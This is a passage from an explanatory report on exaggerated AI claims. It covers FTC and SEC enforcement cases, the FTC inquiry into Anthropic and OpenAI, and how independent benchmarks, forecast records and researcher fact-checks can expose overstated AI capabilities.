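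| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool was 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text | A test put it at 53% | No fine, but it must have evidence for future claims |
| Nate (SEC and Justice Department, 2025) | Its AI completed online purchases | Workers in the Philippines completed them | Fraud charges against the founder |
| Fake crypto trading platform (SEC, 2026) | It offered AI trading signals | The signals never existed | SEC lawsuit over $12.5 million |

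Financial Advisor reports the penalties for the two advisers, who settled without admitting or denying the charges. Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024) gives the terms for DoNotPay. An update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024) gives the outcomes for the online-shop schemes, which allegedly cost customers more than $35 million. In the fifth Operation AI Comply case, the FTC raised a different objection, that the writing tool Rytr could produce fake customer reviews, but it withdrew its order against the company in December 2025.

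Nate is the most serious case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised about $42 million for a shopping app, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* reports that the indictment put the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero". Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) describe the parallel criminal and civil cases as the first about AI washing under the Trump administration, so this kind of enforcement continued after the change of government.

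The 2026 crypto case was closer to an ordinary confidence trick, in which the operators used the term "AI" only to attract investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that they posed as advisers from well-known financial firms and took money from more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups.

Most of these firms were small. Nate's $42 million is about one three-thousandth of what investors committed to OpenAI in March 2026. Regulators could also prove the claims false fairly easily, for example by finding the people who did the work credited to AI. The leading labs do sell AI, and their exaggerations are more often forecasts or vague words like "reasoning", which are much harder to challenge in court. The lack of similar cases against them is therefore weak evidence that they don't exaggerate.

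Customer lawsuits can be a bigger threat to a large company than regulators. Apple settled one over its missing Siri features for $250 million, far more than any payment in the table.

### Is the SEC watching the labs?

In late October 2026, as investors worried about a bubble and circular deals, the SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). He said "enforcement will be present" where companies don't give investors accurate information. But he named no company or deal (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

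The SEC has no special rule on AI claims. Its staff said in 2024 that companies need a reasonable basis for what they say about AI's prospects, and in December 2025 an advisory committee recommended making companies define AI. Neither step created a binding requirement. The government has also begun calling AI "super intelligence", according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), so a company that used the term loosely could reply that the government does too.

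The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, 40% fewer than two years earlier. WilmerHale tells its clients that this doesn't mean lower risk, because the agency's leaders want to do more and say they don't measure success by the number of cases. The firm defends companies against the SEC, so it has a reason to stress the risk. A full year under Woodcock, who took over in May, should make it clearer whether enforcement has become more selective or just weaker.

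### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began a consumer protection inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On October 14 the agency sent the two labs subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

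The request for marketing materials makes the inquiry relevant to hype, because the FTC can act when a company misleads its users. But the inquiry seems to be mainly about whether the labs' products are safe, rather than whether they work as well as advertised. A subpoena is also a way to collect evidence and doesn't accuse a company of wrongdoing.

On October 26, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. The prospectus warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that the government would probably continue to scrutinize the company disproportionately. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) wrote that the agency's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for that is weak,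 because OpenAI also received a subpoena and the FTC had demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the subpoenas went out, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Unlike most AI-washing cases, this one is about what a leading lab told the public.

### Independent tests

Outside tests are best at catching exaggerated claims about products people can already use. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, tested the version of OpenAI's o3 that customers received in April 2025. It scored about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced the previous December. The announced figure may have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, but customers didn't get that version.

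A model can also do well on standard tests and disappoint at real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it gave six models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. But two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

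This is good evidence against a claim that these models can already replace a researcher at Epoch AI. It is weaker evidence about jobs in law or medicine, and grading by hand depends partly on the grader's judgment. Such a trial also couldn't check what a lab says about a model it hasn't released.

Labs can make even an honest test misleading by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by five points, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average.

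AI companies can also fund the benchmarks used to test their models. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a math benchmark built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems and answers. Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced o3. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems and answers, but outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept that agreement.

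A tester that refuses payment can still depend on labs for access. METR has said it takes no money from labs for its evaluations, but it has used free access to their models. A tester that needs a lab's permission to study an unreleased model has a reason not to offend the lab. Laws requiring labs to give qualified testers access would reduce this pressure.

### Records of predictions

Public records such as AI Forecast Ledger make it easier to spot people who repeatedly promise a breakthrough next year. A single failed forecast shows little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong one time in ten when 90% confident. But if someone makes ten unrelated forecasts at 90% confidence and only six come true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

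Few company leaders give probabilities, and many of their promises have no date or clear test. Track records also come too late to protect investors, since a company can raise money in 2026 on a forecast about 2030. Whoever judges whether a forecast came true has some influence over the result, as OpenAI did when it graded its own "intern-level" research assistant.

### Fact-checking by researchers

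Researchers can catch claims that are accurate but misleading, as well as false ones. Many respondents to the AAAI survey supported such fact-checking as a response to hype. In March 2023 OpenAI said GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, was around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that this ranking relied on a group that included many people who had already failed the exam. GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among people who passed.

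Martínez's paper appeared in a journal a year after OpenAI's announcement, when the original figure had already spread widely. Few claims are checked by someone like Thomas Bloom, who quickly corrected OpenAI's post about the Erdős problems. The experts who know a lab's unreleased models best usually work there, and some outside experts hope to be hired by the lab or depend on it for funding.
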